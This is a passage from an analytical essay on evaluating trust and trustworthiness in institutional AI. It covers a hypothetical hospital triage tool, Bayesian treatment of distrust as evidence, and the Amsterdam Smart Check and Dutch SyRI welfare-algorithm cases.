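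These estimates are less precise for small groups. If an auditor checks 100 Group B cases and finds the tool right in 70, the margin of error is about 9 points either way. Estimates of over-reliance are even less precise because they use only the cases where the tool was wrong. With 30 wrong rankings, Group B's 22% has a margin of about 15 points. A sample of 100 Group A patients would contain only 10 wrong rankings, so the margin around its 62% would be about 30 points. The hospital would need to collect cases for many months, or pool them with those of similar hospitals, to be confident that Group B is better at telling right rankings from wrong ones.

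### What accuracy leaves out

An accurate tool can have an untrustworthy operator, like the hospital described earlier that shared records with an immigration agency. Official definitions of trustworthy AI go beyond accuracy. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (Mamun, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh, 2026) summarises the two best-known lists, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the European Union's expert group. Both include privacy and accountability, and the European guidelines also call for redress, a way for people to have a wrong put right. Jacovi and colleagues matched the European requirements with technical methods for checking them, and had several methods for explaining a model's outputs but none for redress. An evaluator has to look for evidence of redress in the hospital's files.

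The same reasoning about gaps applies there. Suppose the hospital has made three commitments to all its patients, and an auditor checks its records for the past year.

| Commitment | Kept for Group A | Kept for Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer complaints about a ranking within 14 days | 92% | 55% |
| Provide a nurse within 15 minutes of a request | 88% | 71% |
| Use records only for treatment | No known breach | 400 records sent to an immigration agency |

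If Group B's patients believe the hospital answers about half of their complaints on time, their gap is −0.05 and their distrust of the complaints procedure is well calibrated.

The third commitment shows how a percentage can hide serious harm. If the hospital holds 40,000 records of Group B patients, it kept 99% of them private. That would be its best result as a rate, but the other 1% could include records of people who now face deportation. Serious breaches need a separate line in the report so that they aren't averaged with good results elsewhere. *CRiDiT* ran into a related problem. It reduced all its evidence to one score for the person and one for the machine, and could then no longer trace what had produced a gap. It recommends that the next version keep the underlying evidence.

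A low number of complaints in a log may mean that patients are content, or that they have given up. The families suing UnitedHealthcare allege that the company relied on almost nobody appealing. An auditor could find out which explanation applies by interviewing a sample of patients who received wrong rankings and asking whether they knew they could complain, and why they did or didn't.

Questionnaires can help with this side of the contract if they include direct questions about it. The scale that Beltrão and colleagues used includes statements about "structural assurance", the belief that legal, contractual or physical safeguards protect people who use a technology. An evaluator can compare the answers with the facts. If most of Group B believes that nobody outside the hospital could overturn a ranking, and no outside body has that power, the group is well informed.

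### Who decides what counts as trustworthy

Every measure so far requires someone to decide what counts as a right ranking, how bad a wrong one is, and which commitments belong in the contract. Data can't settle these questions, and at present the developer or the institution usually does. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, reviewed 43 papers from two leading conferences on AI ethics and found that research concentrated on technical qualities at the expense of social ones. They describe trustworthiness as a contested concept "shaped by those with the power to define it".

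Developers also have to choose a measure of fairness. Suppose that 30% of Group A's patients and 20% of Group B's are urgent cases. The tool identifies 80% of the urgent patients in each group and wrongly marks 10% of the others as urgent, so its error rates are the same for both groups. But 77% of the Group A patients it marks as urgent really are urgent, compared with 67% in Group B. A nurse who noticed this might take Group B's urgent rankings less seriously. To make an urgent label equally reliable in both groups, developers would have to give up the equal error rates. Jacovi and colleagues point out that no system can satisfy every formal definition of fairness at once. *Real world deployment of a pancreatic cancer risk model* gives a real example. Black patients whom the model flagged were more likely than flagged patients in other groups to have cancer, but its risk estimates were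 least well calibrated for Black patients, so whether it served them better or worse depends on the measure.

The people harmed by the errors have a strong claim to a say in such choices, and they know things that the hospital doesn't. Group B's patients could explain why a wrong low ranking harms them so much, and so put the harm nearer 9 than 1. If the hospital had agreed on that figure with them in advance, it would have known that its campaign was a bad idea before starting it.

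The hospital, representatives of Group B and an outside auditor could write the contract together before anyone sees the results. It would state which outcome makes a ranking right, which errors matter most and by how much, which groups the auditor will report separately, and what the hospital may do with patients' records. Agreeing on these terms first makes it harder for either side to choose a measure that suits it later. The hospital should pay the representatives and let them hire their own statistician. Otherwise they will depend on the hospital to explain its figures.

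There are sensible objections to setting criteria jointly with Group B. A few representatives can't speak for everyone in the group, whose members differ in income, health and experience of the hospital. Managers may pick the people they find easiest to deal with. Patients may also underrate a technical danger that an engineer would see at once. Letting the group choose its own representatives and publishing any disagreements would reduce the first two problems, and the auditor can point out technical dangers. Group B can help decide that missed emergencies matter most, but not how many the tool misses, which is a matter of fact.

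### What short experiments miss

Most of the evidence about appropriate reliance comes from brief encounters. Of the 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 used novices, often crowd workers recruited online, and 7 only simulated the AI. According to the review, the measures usually cover one-off interactions. Ventura and colleagues' participants spent about half an hour on the whole study, and their calibration showed no sign of improving over the 15 cases. Such studies are good at showing how people react to an unfamiliar system run by strangers, but Group B has known its hospital for decades.

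That difference can distort the manipulation protocol. Suppose three volunteers estimate trust from a record of kept and broken commitments, using the same formula as before. The researchers show each of them five good results in a row, which they count the same way as past experience.

| Record before the study | Trust before | Trust after five good results | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.86 | +0.36 |
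| 4 of 10 commitments kept | 0.42 | 0.59 | +0.17 |
| 40 of 100 commitments kept | 0.40 | 0.43 | +0.03 |

The third volunteer reasons exactly as the others do but has far more evidence, so her trust hardly moves. A researcher who followed the protocol would wrongly conclude that her distrust has little to do with how the system performs. Shorter experiments will make experienced people look more stubborn and newcomers more sensible. Her trust would rise faster if she regarded the tool as separate from the hospital, and researchers could ask her whether she does.

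Recruitment also distorts the results, because experiments, like surveys, tend to miss the most distrustful patients. Those who do take part know that they are in an experiment and that nobody will send them home while they are having a heart attack.

A better study would follow the same patients for several years, through real changes such as a new version of the tool or a new complaints procedure. At each stage, researchers would record what patients had experienced or heard, how much they trusted the hospital, and whether they accepted its advice. They could then distinguish patients who heard about an improvement and discounted it from those who never heard about it. Researchers would need to be patient, because a Group B patient needs to see the hospital keep 30 commitments in a row to reach Group A's original level of trust, which will take 15 years if she sees two a year.

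## Distrust as evidence that an institution must answer

A hospital cannot wait 15 years for a study before deciding what to do about Group B's distrust of its triage tool. It could treat the distrust as a deficit in its patients. Or it could treat it as an accountability signal, meaning information that gives an institution reason to investigate itself and a duty to answer to those affected. The argument for the second response runs as follows:

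1. People who are subject to a system see failures that its evaluators miss.
2. Their distrust partly reflects those failures.
3. Their distrust is therefore evidence about the system.
4. An institution with power over people owes them an answer when it has evidence that it may be harming them.

The first premise is true of some failures. A patient knows she mentioned chest pain to the receptionist, but an auditor working from hospital records knows only what the receptionist typed. However, the Black patients whom the cost-predicting algorithm passed over for extra care could not have seen what was happening to them. Outsiders are also poor at guessing what affected people think. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which people who did not receive welfare benefits overestimated how much recipients trusted AI, even when paid for accuracy.

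The second premise is empirical and can be false. The institution may learn nothing new about a system even from justified distrust, such as when a Group B patient distrusts the triage tool only because the hospital mistreated her mother.

The fourth premise is moral. It requires the hospital to answer its patients but not to obey them. For example, the hospital could answer that it checked their complaint and found it mistaken.

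### Unequal risk and warranted distrust

Knowles, Fledderjohann and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy AI and the Logics of Intersectional Resistance*, argue in detail for taking distrust seriously in this way. They start from Baier's idea that trusting means accepting vulnerability, and add that some people have much more to lose by it. Someone who lives from one benefit payment to the next may reasonably want stronger evidence that a system is reliable than someone with savings would. Earlier research often treated willingness to trust as a stable personality trait, but Knowles and colleagues think it depends on people's circumstances and would change if those did.

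Knowles and colleagues also argue that AI harms some people in ways that benefit others. The sociologist Herbert Gans listed the uses that better-off people have for a class of "undeserving" poor, who serve as scapegoats, hold down wages and create jobs for the professionals who manage them. Knowles and colleagues think that AI is helping to create a "digital underclass" with similar uses. When software labels people as likely criminals or benefit cheats, its apparent objectivity makes harsh treatment look deserved. People labelled low-risk feel safer, while those labelled high-risk may lose their income or liberty, so the two groups can reasonably reach opposite views of the same system. People who belong to several marginalised groups may suffer more than the separate harms to each group would suggest, which is what "intersectional" refers to in the paper's title.

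Knowles and colleagues conclude that distrust of such systems is warranted, and that people can come to it through experience of callous institutions without having been harmed by AI. This is convincing as a claim about what people have reason to believe, but it supports distrust of an institution better than distrust of any particular system. The argument from Gans has a further weakness, because somebody can benefit from a harm without that benefit being the reason it continues. Knowles and colleagues call their account speculative and do not estimate how many people distrust AI for these reasons.

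They propose new aims for three familiar principles of trustworthy AI.

| Principle | Usual aim | Aim that Knowles and colleagues propose |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Experts show other experts that a system meets agreed standards | Developers answer to the people whose vulnerability they manage |
| Transparency | Developers disclose how they built the system | Developers also admit what they still need to find out, and the public can reject the system |
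| Fairness | Error rates are equal across groups | Institutions doubt their ability to judge who deserves help, and use AI to get help to people |

They call the new form of accountability "stewardship". Developers would start from problems that the most vulnerable people actually have, listen to them, work with them until the problems are solved, and assess the results with them before and after release.

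Most people can't do much with technical documents, and Knowles and colleagues' proposal on transparency responds to this. They also want organisations to accept some vulnerability of their own. For example, a lender that uses AI to reduce its losses from unpaid loans exposes applicants to wrongful refusals. Under the proposal, the lender would say publicly what it stands to lose from those refusals, such as business and reputation.

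On fairness, they point out that a system can have equal error rates and still serve a bad purpose. Past behaviour often reflects poverty or heavy surveillance more than character, so they want institutions to collect evidence about people's circumstances and be sceptical of what AI can infer about them. They also suggest using the same predictions to find people who need support. This works better for welfare than for triage, where somebody has to wait even if the hospital is humble about its predictions.

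An institution's power over people is a better basis than their trust for its duty to answer them. A welfare applicant needs the money whether or not she trusts the city, and the city holds the records that would show whether her suspicions are correct. Knowles and colleagues derive the duty from trust, because a person who entrusts herself to someone gives them a responsibility not to betray her. But people who distrust an institution have not entrusted themselves to it.

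### How much distrust can tell an institution

Suppose that, before hearing from anyone, an institution thinks there is a 20% chance that its system harms a certain group. If the system does harm them, general distrust will be widespread in the group 80% of the time. If it doesn't, general distrust will still be widespread 40% of the time, because people have other reasons for it. When the institution finds widespread distrust, Bayes' theorem gives the new probability of harm:

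(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.16 / 0.48 = 33%.

A specific complaint, such as one that the triage tool keeps giving low rankings to patients with sickle cell pain, is better evidence. Suppose 20 of 100 systems are harmful, and such a complaint appears for 60% of the harmful systems and 10% of the others. It would then appear for 12 harmful systems and 8 harmless ones, so the complaint raises the probability of harm from 20% to 60%.

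| Signal | Harmful systems with the signal | Harmless systems with the signal | Chance of harm if the signal is present | Chance of harm if it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General distrust | 16 of 20 | 32 of 80 | 33% | 8% |
| Specific complaint | 12 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 60% | 10% |

The strength of a signal as evidence of harm depends on how much more often it appears when there is harm than when there is none. General distrust is twice as likely with harm as without it, and a specific complaint is six times as likely. If a second patient independently reports the same fault, the probability of harm rises from 60% to 90%, but it stays at 60% if she is only repeating what the first patient told her.

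After finding general distrust, the institution should still think the system is probably harmless, but it may have good reason to investigate. If an investigation would reliably find and end any harm, and leaving the harm in place would be four times as bad as the burden of investigating, then investigating is worthwhile whenever the chance of harm is above 25%. Finding general distrust raises that chance from 20% to 33%, which is enough to justify an investigation.

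The worse an institution has treated a community, the less it can learn about any one system from that community's general distrust. Suppose a hospital has treated a community like Group B so badly that 95% of harmful systems and 90% of harmless ones would meet with general distrust. Finding distrust then raises the probability that a system is harmful only from 20% to 21%. The hospital's own conduct made the distrust uninformative, so it would be perverse to use this as an excuse for ignoring it. The hospital should ask patients for specifics instead.

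A lack of complaints can be uninformative too. If patients don't know that the hospital uses AI, or expect staff to punish them for complaining, they might complain about only 10% of harmful systems and 5% of harmless ones. Hearing no complaint would then lower the probability of harm from 20% to 19%. Even with the original figures, patients make no specific complaint about 8 of the 20 harmful systems, so a hospital that listens carefully to its patients still needs audits.

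### Amsterdam's Smart Check

These rates are invented, but real disputes show what general and specific distrust look like. In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications for investigation. Investigators can demand bank records and visit homes unannounced, and they find no wrongdoing in more than half of the applications they investigate. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations to score each applicant on 15 characteristics, including assets and previous benefits.

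Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), from a joint investigation by three news organisations, describes how Amsterdam tried hard to be fair. The city left gender and nationality out of the model, tested for bias and sought outside advice. Its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

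The Participation Council did not. This advisory body of up to 15 people included benefit recipients and their advocates. "We distrusted it from the start," said Anke van der Vliet, a member who had campaigned for women on welfare since the 1970s. The council had reason to be wary. In an earlier scandal, which brought down the national government in 2021, officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, of childcare benefit fraud.

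In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. According to openresearch.amsterdam, it had three objections:

- Treating characteristics such as year of birth as signs of fraud was discriminatory.
- Processing so much personal data to catch a small share of irregular applications was disproportionate. The council put fraudulent applications at around 3%.
- The city was using algorithms on its citizens without transparency or democratic control.

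The city removed age and some other variables but carried on. Two months later, it tested the first model and found it biased against migrants (Lighthouse Reports, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*).

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Flagged wrongly, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
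| Flagged, among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Needed no investigation, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse by the last. The city had chosen the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. It then gave some cases in the training data more weight and others less, and the gap between Western and non-Western nationals almost disappeared.

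In 2023 the city ran the revised model on nearly 1,600 live applications, and bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Lighthouse Reports found that it also led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted one. The city, by contrast, reported fewer false alarms than under the old method and an inconclusive test for bias. By either account, the city could not show that the model was free of discrimination, and the alderman responsible ended the project in November 2023. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

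The council was right that the model might discriminate, and the experts who approved it were too confident. But the council did not foresee that the model would end up wrongly flagging Dutch nationals more often than migrants. Its objection about proportionality was a value judgement that no bias test could settle, though the pilot strengthened it by showing how little the city gained from the intrusion.

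Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have supported Smart Check, because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system. If he was right, the council would have objected whether or not the model was harmful, so its overall opposition was weak evidence about this model. But its point about year of birth was specific enough that the city acted on it.

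The unfairness continued after the pilot ended, because applications went back to caseworkers, whose choices the city had already found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Van der Vliet was not surprised and said the council had always called the existing process discriminatory. Its members had been complaining about the whole welfare department, including the algorithm. The city promised a report on human bias in the process, then postponed it several times.

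### SyRI and the problem of secrecy

The people who objected to SyRI, the Dutch system for detecting benefit fraud, had far less information. The system could combine 17 categories of government data, including work, debts, housing and benefits, to flag residents of a chosen neighbourhood for investigation. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Inzet SyRI in Bloemhof en Hillesluis* (2018), an official notice, announced that the city would run the data of every household in two districts through the system. The law did not require anyone to tell the residents individually.

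Many residents learned of the surveillance system at a meeting with trade union representatives. Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Neighbourhood unites to stop invasive surveillance system* describes them as worried, confused and angry. Cor de Geus, a community coordinator, objected to the invasion of privacy and to the government's choice of lower-income areas like his. DutchNews.nl (2019) reported that Rotterdam's mayor ended the city's project in 2019 because "it went too far". By then, civil rights groups had taken the national government to court, and the trade union confederation FNV had joined them.

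The government kept SyRI's risk model secret, arguing that fraudsters would otherwise adapt to it. One known warning sign was low water use, which could mean that a claimant was living with someone else. Vervloesem (2020) points out in *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* that it could also mean the claimant used rainwater, lived frugally or had a broken meter. Unlike an analyst, a resident would know that her meter was broken, but she could correct the mistake only if someone told her that the system had flagged her and why.

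The Hague District Court (2020) ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life because it was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". The judges saw a risk that the system made biased connections based on low socio-economic status or an immigrant background, but without seeing the risk model, they could not tell whether the government had dealt with that risk. The objectors were right that nobody outside the government could check SyRI, but the court did not establish that the system had discriminated against anyone. Vervloesem cites a 2019 investigation by the newspaper *de Volkskrant*, which found that SyRI had detected no new cases of fraud.

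### Whether any of this distrust was mistaken

The court rejected the objectors' claims that there was no pressing social need for the SyRI legislation and that it allowed the government to collect data at random. It also accepted that the government was not using data mining or deep learning in SyRI at the time, though the law left room for both. On these points the objectors' suspicions went further than their evidence, partly because the government had withheld what they needed to know. The ruling therefore contradicts the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's account, which describes one of the campaign's lawyers as surprised that the judges agreed "on every single point".

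Clear cases in which a community distrusted a public algorithm and a thorough audit then cleared it are hard to find. They may not be rare, though, because journalists and courts tend to investigate systems that already look bad, and a finding that a system works well is less newsworthy. Smart Check and SyRI therefore show that distrust can point to real problems, but not how often it does.

Specific distrust can be mistaken, as when people believe that standard HIV drugs are poison. Specific claims are useful because someone can check them, and institutions should expect some to be wrong. With the figures used earlier, 8 of every 20 specific complaints are about harmless systems.

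### Refusals, opt-outs and complaints

An institution can look for distrust before anyone formally objects. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to audit speech-to-text software, which often serves speakers of minority languages and dialects badly. The audit would check for three harms: wrong transcripts, misunderstood meanings and mistrust. Evidence of mistrust would include how often people abandon the system, opt out or have to correct it, along with complaint logs, trust questionnaires and short interviews.

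The interviews are necessary because the same behaviour can have different causes. Cunningham and colleagues note that communities with a history of surveillance may reject a speech system that works perfectly, because they object to being recorded. A more accurate system would not help these communities, who might instead want it to stop recording them.

Changes in behaviour are often more informative than levels. Group B's 50% refusal rate for the triage tool could reflect decades of history. But suppose that after a software update, refusals rise from 50% to 65% among Group B patients with abdominal pain and stay at 50% among other Group B patients. Old grievances can't easily explain that rise, so the hospital can start by checking how the update changed the tool's handling of abdominal pain in Group B patients.

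Complaint counts can mislead unless the hospital compares them with the number of errors. Suppose each group has 1,000 patients, and the tool is wrong for 10% of Group A and 30% of Group B, as before.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rankings | 100 | 300 |
| Complaints about wrong rankings | 20 | 15 |
| Complaints per 100 wrong rankings | 20 | 5 |

Group B's patients suffer three times as many errors but are a quarter as likely to complain about each one, so the group makes fewer complaints overall. A manager who saw only the totals might think that Group B was better served.

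In *Informed Refusal*, the sociologist Ruha Benjamin (2016) observes that refusals are easy to misread because "informed consent" ties giving information to granting permission, as if people who understood a proposal would naturally agree to it. She proposes "informed refusal" as its counterpart, so that institutions expect some well-informed people to say no. She doesn't regard refusal as good in itself, but she thinks institutions should examine their own trustworthiness before they look for a defect in the people who refuse.

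One of her examples is Sethe Hart, who had been taking her granddaughter to a sickle cell clinic for years. When a specialist recommended an inhaler, Hart asked several questions, then decided on daily walks instead. She expected the staff to credit the inhaler when the girl's breathing improved. If they did, the clinic's records would show a patient who had followed advice and benefited from it, and Hart's unrecorded refusal would count as evidence that the inhaler worked.

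Benjamin's second case concerns the San, an Indigenous people of southern Africa. Geneticists obtained consent from individual San people to study their genomes but bypassed the councils that represented them. When other researchers later invited council members to a workshop, an elder opened a session with a prayer in Tswana. A younger member declined to translate it because nobody had translated most of the English discussion for them. A form that recorded only whether each person had consented would omit the complaints about bypassing the councils and the lack of translation.

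In Benjamin's third case, refusing was dangerous. In 2009 the UK Border Agency began testing asylum seekers' DNA, hair and nails to check which country they came from. Geneticists protested that genes do not follow national borders. The agency called the samples voluntary, but its instructions allowed officials to count a refusal against an applicant's credibility. Under such a rule, even a 100% consent rate would not be evidence that applicants accepted the test. Most of the public objections came from refugee advocates and scientists, because the applicants risked deportation. Benjamin concludes that institutions must build in a safe way to refuse, rather than leave vulnerable people to challenge authority on their own.

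The hospital must therefore ensure that asking for a nurse doesn't make a patient wait longer. Otherwise the refusal rate will partly measure how many patients are able to wait.

### Objections to relying on distrust

The philosopher Jason D'Cruz thinks people underrate the dangers of distrust. Distrust leads them to interpret ambiguous behaviour in the worst way and to avoid the encounters that might change their minds. People who sense that others expect the worst of them may start to behave accordingly. Distrust also wrongs those who have done nothing to deserve it. In *Trust and Distrust*, he notes that distrust, unlike a neutral attitude of "wait and see", usually comes with contempt, fear or cynicism. He recommends "humble trust", which involves doubting one's own feelings of distrust and staying curious about who might respond well to being trusted.

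Cunningham and colleagues describe how distrust of software can become self-fulfilling. When people in a community stop using a speech system, its developers receive fewer corrections and less speech from that community. The system then serves the community even worse, which deepens the distrust. The same could happen to Group B if the hospital improves its tool using only data from the patients who accept it.

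This objection is strongest when the distrust is directed at individuals. A Group B patient who assumes that a new nurse is hostile may insult someone who would have treated her well. An institution has no feelings to hurt, and it can investigate without conceding guilt. The philosopher Hale Demir-Doğuoğlu, in *Distrust, Privilege, and the Quest for Invulnerability* (Blog of the APA), distinguishes distrust "from the bottom", which oppressed people use to protect themselves, from distrust "from the top", which privileged people use to protect their position. Who holds power affects who gets hurt, but it doesn't make distrust accurate, and a patient can be unfair to a nurse who has little power herself.

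D'Cruz's worry applies at least as well to institutions that distrust the public. The groups that sued over SyRI argued that the government was looking for fraud only in supposed problem areas. It would find more irregularities there than in places it never searched, which would confirm those areas' reputation. A welfare office has far more power to act on a self-confirming suspicion than an applicant does.

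Misinformation can make complaints weaker evidence of harm. Suppose a false rumour raises the share of harmless systems that draw specific complaints from 10% to 40%. The chance that a complaint points to real harm then drops from 60% to 27%. An institution can limit this effect by counting independent witnesses rather than messages, and by asking each witness what happened and when. It should also correct false claims plainly. Its corrections will be more credible if it publishes enough information for others to check them. The Dutch government refused to do this with SyRI.

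The objection about burden is harder to answer, because treating distrust as evidence could leave harmed people with the unpaid work of inspecting the institutions that harmed them. Van der Vliet was in her seventies and still keeping a stack of papers on Smart Check. In 2022 FNV set up its own reporting point, where people on benefits could check whether their municipality had marked them as possible fraudsters. It did so because 158 municipalities had used a "fraud scorecard" that could make an applicant a suspect for having once been a builder or a hairdresser. The municipalities knew whom they had scored and could have told them directly.

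The argument for accountability concerns what an institution should do with distrust that already exists. It doesn't require anyone to produce distrust or document it. The hospital can analyse its own records of refusals and complaints, pay patients who help interpret them, and hire the auditors. It shouldn't rely on Group B to discover every fault, because that duty is the hospital's.

### What turns a signal into accountability

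Many institutions collect complaints without being held accountable. Distrust leads to accountability only if someone is responsible for receiving it, must investigate and reply, must appear before a forum that can judge the reply, and faces consequences if the judgement is unfavourable. Smart Check and SyRI each met these conditions only in part.

| Condition | Smart Check | SyRI |
|---|---|---|
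| Named recipient | The project team met the Participation Council | Residents often did not know they were being screened |
| Duty to investigate and reply | The city tested for bias but was free to reject the council's advice | The government kept the risk model secret |
| Forum that can judge | City councillors first heard of the pilot in the month set for its launch | A court could judge the law but could not inspect the model |
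| Consequences | The alderman ended the pilot | The court struck down the legislation, but similar profiling continued |

When a named person receives reports about the tool, patients do not have to work out whether the nurse, the hospital or the software company is at fault. The hospital could make its medical director responsible for every report and for pursuing the company.

The duty to investigate can grow with the strength of the evidence. General distrust in Group B might oblige the hospital to explain the tool and ask patients what they have noticed. A specific complaint would require the hospital to review similar cases within a fixed time and reply in writing with the results. Several independent reports of the same fault could require it to suspend the tool for the patients concerned until it has investigated. Cunningham and colleagues similarly want each reported failure to become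 a "repair obligation", which the system's owner must record, rank by importance and address. If people disagree about a failure, evaluators from the affected community would decide and give written reasons.

The forum needs access to the evidence and independence from the institution. The Hague District Court did not have SyRI's risk model, but it held the secrecy against the government. A panel judging the triage tool could do the same, so the hospital would gain nothing by withholding records. People also need a right to bring their case. The national council that represents benefit clients was a plaintiff in the SyRI case, but the judges ruled its claims inadmissible because it had no legal personality. Amsterdam's Participation Council could only give advice, and it has been defunct since 2024.

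Consequences have to apply to the practice that people objected to, or an institution can drop one system and build another like it. Less than three months after the SyRI judgment, the Dutch government introduced a data-sharing bill that critics called "Super SyRI". Lighthouse Reports' *The Algorithm Addiction* found that the authorities had singled out dozens of low-income neighbourhoods for profiling much like SyRI's. For the hospital, the panel would need the power to suspend the tool, order a correction and compensate patients the tool had harmed. Its orders should also cover any replacement that works the same way.

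Distrust may hardly fall even when an institution does all this. In the research that the Max Planck Society describes, a hypothetical right of appeal increased trust in AI only slightly, and people on benefits still rejected the use of AI in welfare decisions. The purpose of an appeal is to correct wrong decisions, and it can do that for people who never come to trust the agency that made them. A manager who judged the right of appeal by its effect on trust might abolish it even if it was correcting errors.

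## What evaluation should aim for: acceptance, warranted trust or trustworthiness alone

A manager who abolishes a right of appeal because it hardly raises trust makes a mistake only if raising trust is the wrong aim. People who evaluate AI disagree about what the aim should be. Some want to raise acceptance, some want warranted trust, and some would measure trustworthiness and let people decide for themselves whether to trust. Defenders of distrust want evaluators to protect people's power to refuse a system and contest its decisions. The hospital would treat Group B differently under each view.

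### Raising acceptance

A useful system helps only the people who use it. People whom hospitals have served badly often have the most untreated illness, so they have the most to gain from a tool that finds it. An evaluation that left out their refusals would miss much of the harm the tool could prevent. On this view, evaluators should count acceptance and reward a hospital for raising it.

The best evidence for this argument comes from a study of AI eye tests for people with diabetes. Diabetes can damage the retina without causing symptoms at first, so guidelines recommend an annual examination, which many patients miss. In 2020, Johns Hopkins Medicine, an American health system, began installing an AI system that diagnoses this damage from images of the retina, without a doctor, in some of its primary care clinics. *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access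 and health equity* (Huang, Channa and colleagues, 2024) compared these clinics with the others. Between 2019 and 2021, the share of Black patients with diabetes who had their annual test rose by 12.2 percentage points at clinics that adopted the system and fell by 0.6 points at those that didn't. Among patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, it rose by 13.7 points at clinics with the system and fell by 4.9 points at those without it.

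About 2,600 Black patients with diabetes attended the adopting clinics in 2021, so the rise means roughly 320 more of them had the test. The study was observational, so something else about those clinics could explain part of the difference. It also did not establish whether patients with bad results then saw a specialist. Acceptance still matters, because missing this test can harm patients.

The study gives much less support to campaigns for trust. The rise most likely happened because the test became easier to get. Patients at the other clinics had to go elsewhere for an eye examination, and Huang and colleagues cite a focus group in which African American patients mainly blamed transport, lack of time and inconvenience for missing it. Low use may not mean that patients refused the test, because their clinics may not offer it. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous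 AI system* reports that under-resourced clinics serving minority, rural and low-income communities have been slower to adopt this kind of eye test.

Governments also treat distrust as an obstacle to adoption. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 lists it among the reasons that healthcare and other sectors have been slow to adopt AI, according to Fierce Healthcare's *White House releases AI Action Plan, looks to speed adoption in healthcare*. Krüger and Wilson (2022), in *The problem with trust*, think this view of distrust is common and harmful. They examined more than 100 publications on AI and society, which they do not claim are representative, and found a tendency to treat public trust as a resource to extract. AI developers need data from many willing users, and whether the systems deserve those users' trust gets less attention. They also criticise the warning that people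 who refuse AI will be left behind, because it makes sceptics responsible for their own losses.

Krüger and Wilson point out that organisations can cultivate trust without behaving in a trustworthy way. A defender of acceptance can reply that evaluation should aim for acceptance only of tools that have passed an independent test on the people concerned. This is a good reply, and it preserves the argument for the eye test. But evaluators would then have to find out how well a tool serves Group B before they could know whether to want more acceptance, and they cannot learn this from the acceptance rate.

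### Warranted trust and the problem of perfect calibration

The argument for warranted trust starts from the errors that acceptance can spread:

1. Persuasion that does not help people tell right advice from wrong makes them accept more of both.
2. Accepting wrong advice can do more harm than accepting right advice does good, as in the hospital's invented campaign.
3. People whose trust follows how well a system works can benefit from its successes and avoid some of its errors.
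4. Evaluation should therefore reward trust only as far as the system deserves it.

People don't reliably develop this kind of trust on their own. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes experiments in which participants were less readily persuaded by an assistant's false claims than by another assistant's true ones. But when nobody told them which claims were false, they went on to trust the first assistant as much as other participants trusted the second. They may have been confident enough to keep their own opinions but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. A patient could reject one strange ranking and still trust the tool on her next visit.

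The main difficulty for this view is that trust can be perfectly calibrated even when a system is harmful. If everyone rightly distrusts such a system, their trust matches what it deserves, but the system goes on harming them. Suppose an evaluator applies the earlier gap measure, trust minus trustworthiness, to four systems.

| System | Trustworthiness | Trust | Gap | Smaller of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
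| Harmful and distrusted | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Harmful and trusted | 0.2 | 0.8 | +0.6 | 0.2 |
| Good and distrusted | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| Good and mostly trusted | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

The harmful, distrusted system has the smallest gap between trust and trustworthiness of the four. Worse, a hospital with a good but distrusted tool could eliminate its gap by neglecting the tool until its trustworthiness fell from 0.9 to 0.5.

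A defender can answer that warranted trust requires trust as well as warrant, and a community that rightly distrusts everything has hardly any. The last column roughly measures this. It excludes trust that a system doesn't deserve and trust that it deserves but doesn't receive. The neglectful hospital would score 0.5 both before and after, so it would gain nothing. But both harmful systems score 0.2, although the trusted one will probably do more damage. Evaluators therefore need to report trust and trustworthiness separately, and to set a minimum standard of trustworthiness that a system must meet however well calibrated people's trust in it is.

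This answer works, but accepting it means conceding a lot. The aim is now a good system that people have reason to trust, and reaching it mostly means improving the system.

### What warranted distrust costs its holder

Distrust of an institution can be fully warranted and still wear a person out. In *Skepticism, the Virtue of Preemptive Distrust*, Brennan (2023) describes scepticism under oppression as a "burdened virtue", the philosopher Lisa Tessman's term for traits that help people survive or resist oppression but make it harder for them to live well. One of Tessman's examples is anger, which can sustain people through a long fight against injustice but also lead them to lash out at allies.

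Someone whom institutions have repeatedly deceived may check a claim three times and still feel uneasy, whereas a healthy sceptic in ordinary conditions checks it and then relaxes. A Group B patient might take a relative to every appointment, write down what the nurse says and lie awake wondering what went into her file. Her distrust may be perfectly calibrated, but the calibration score doesn't measure her lost sleep or the relative's lost wages.

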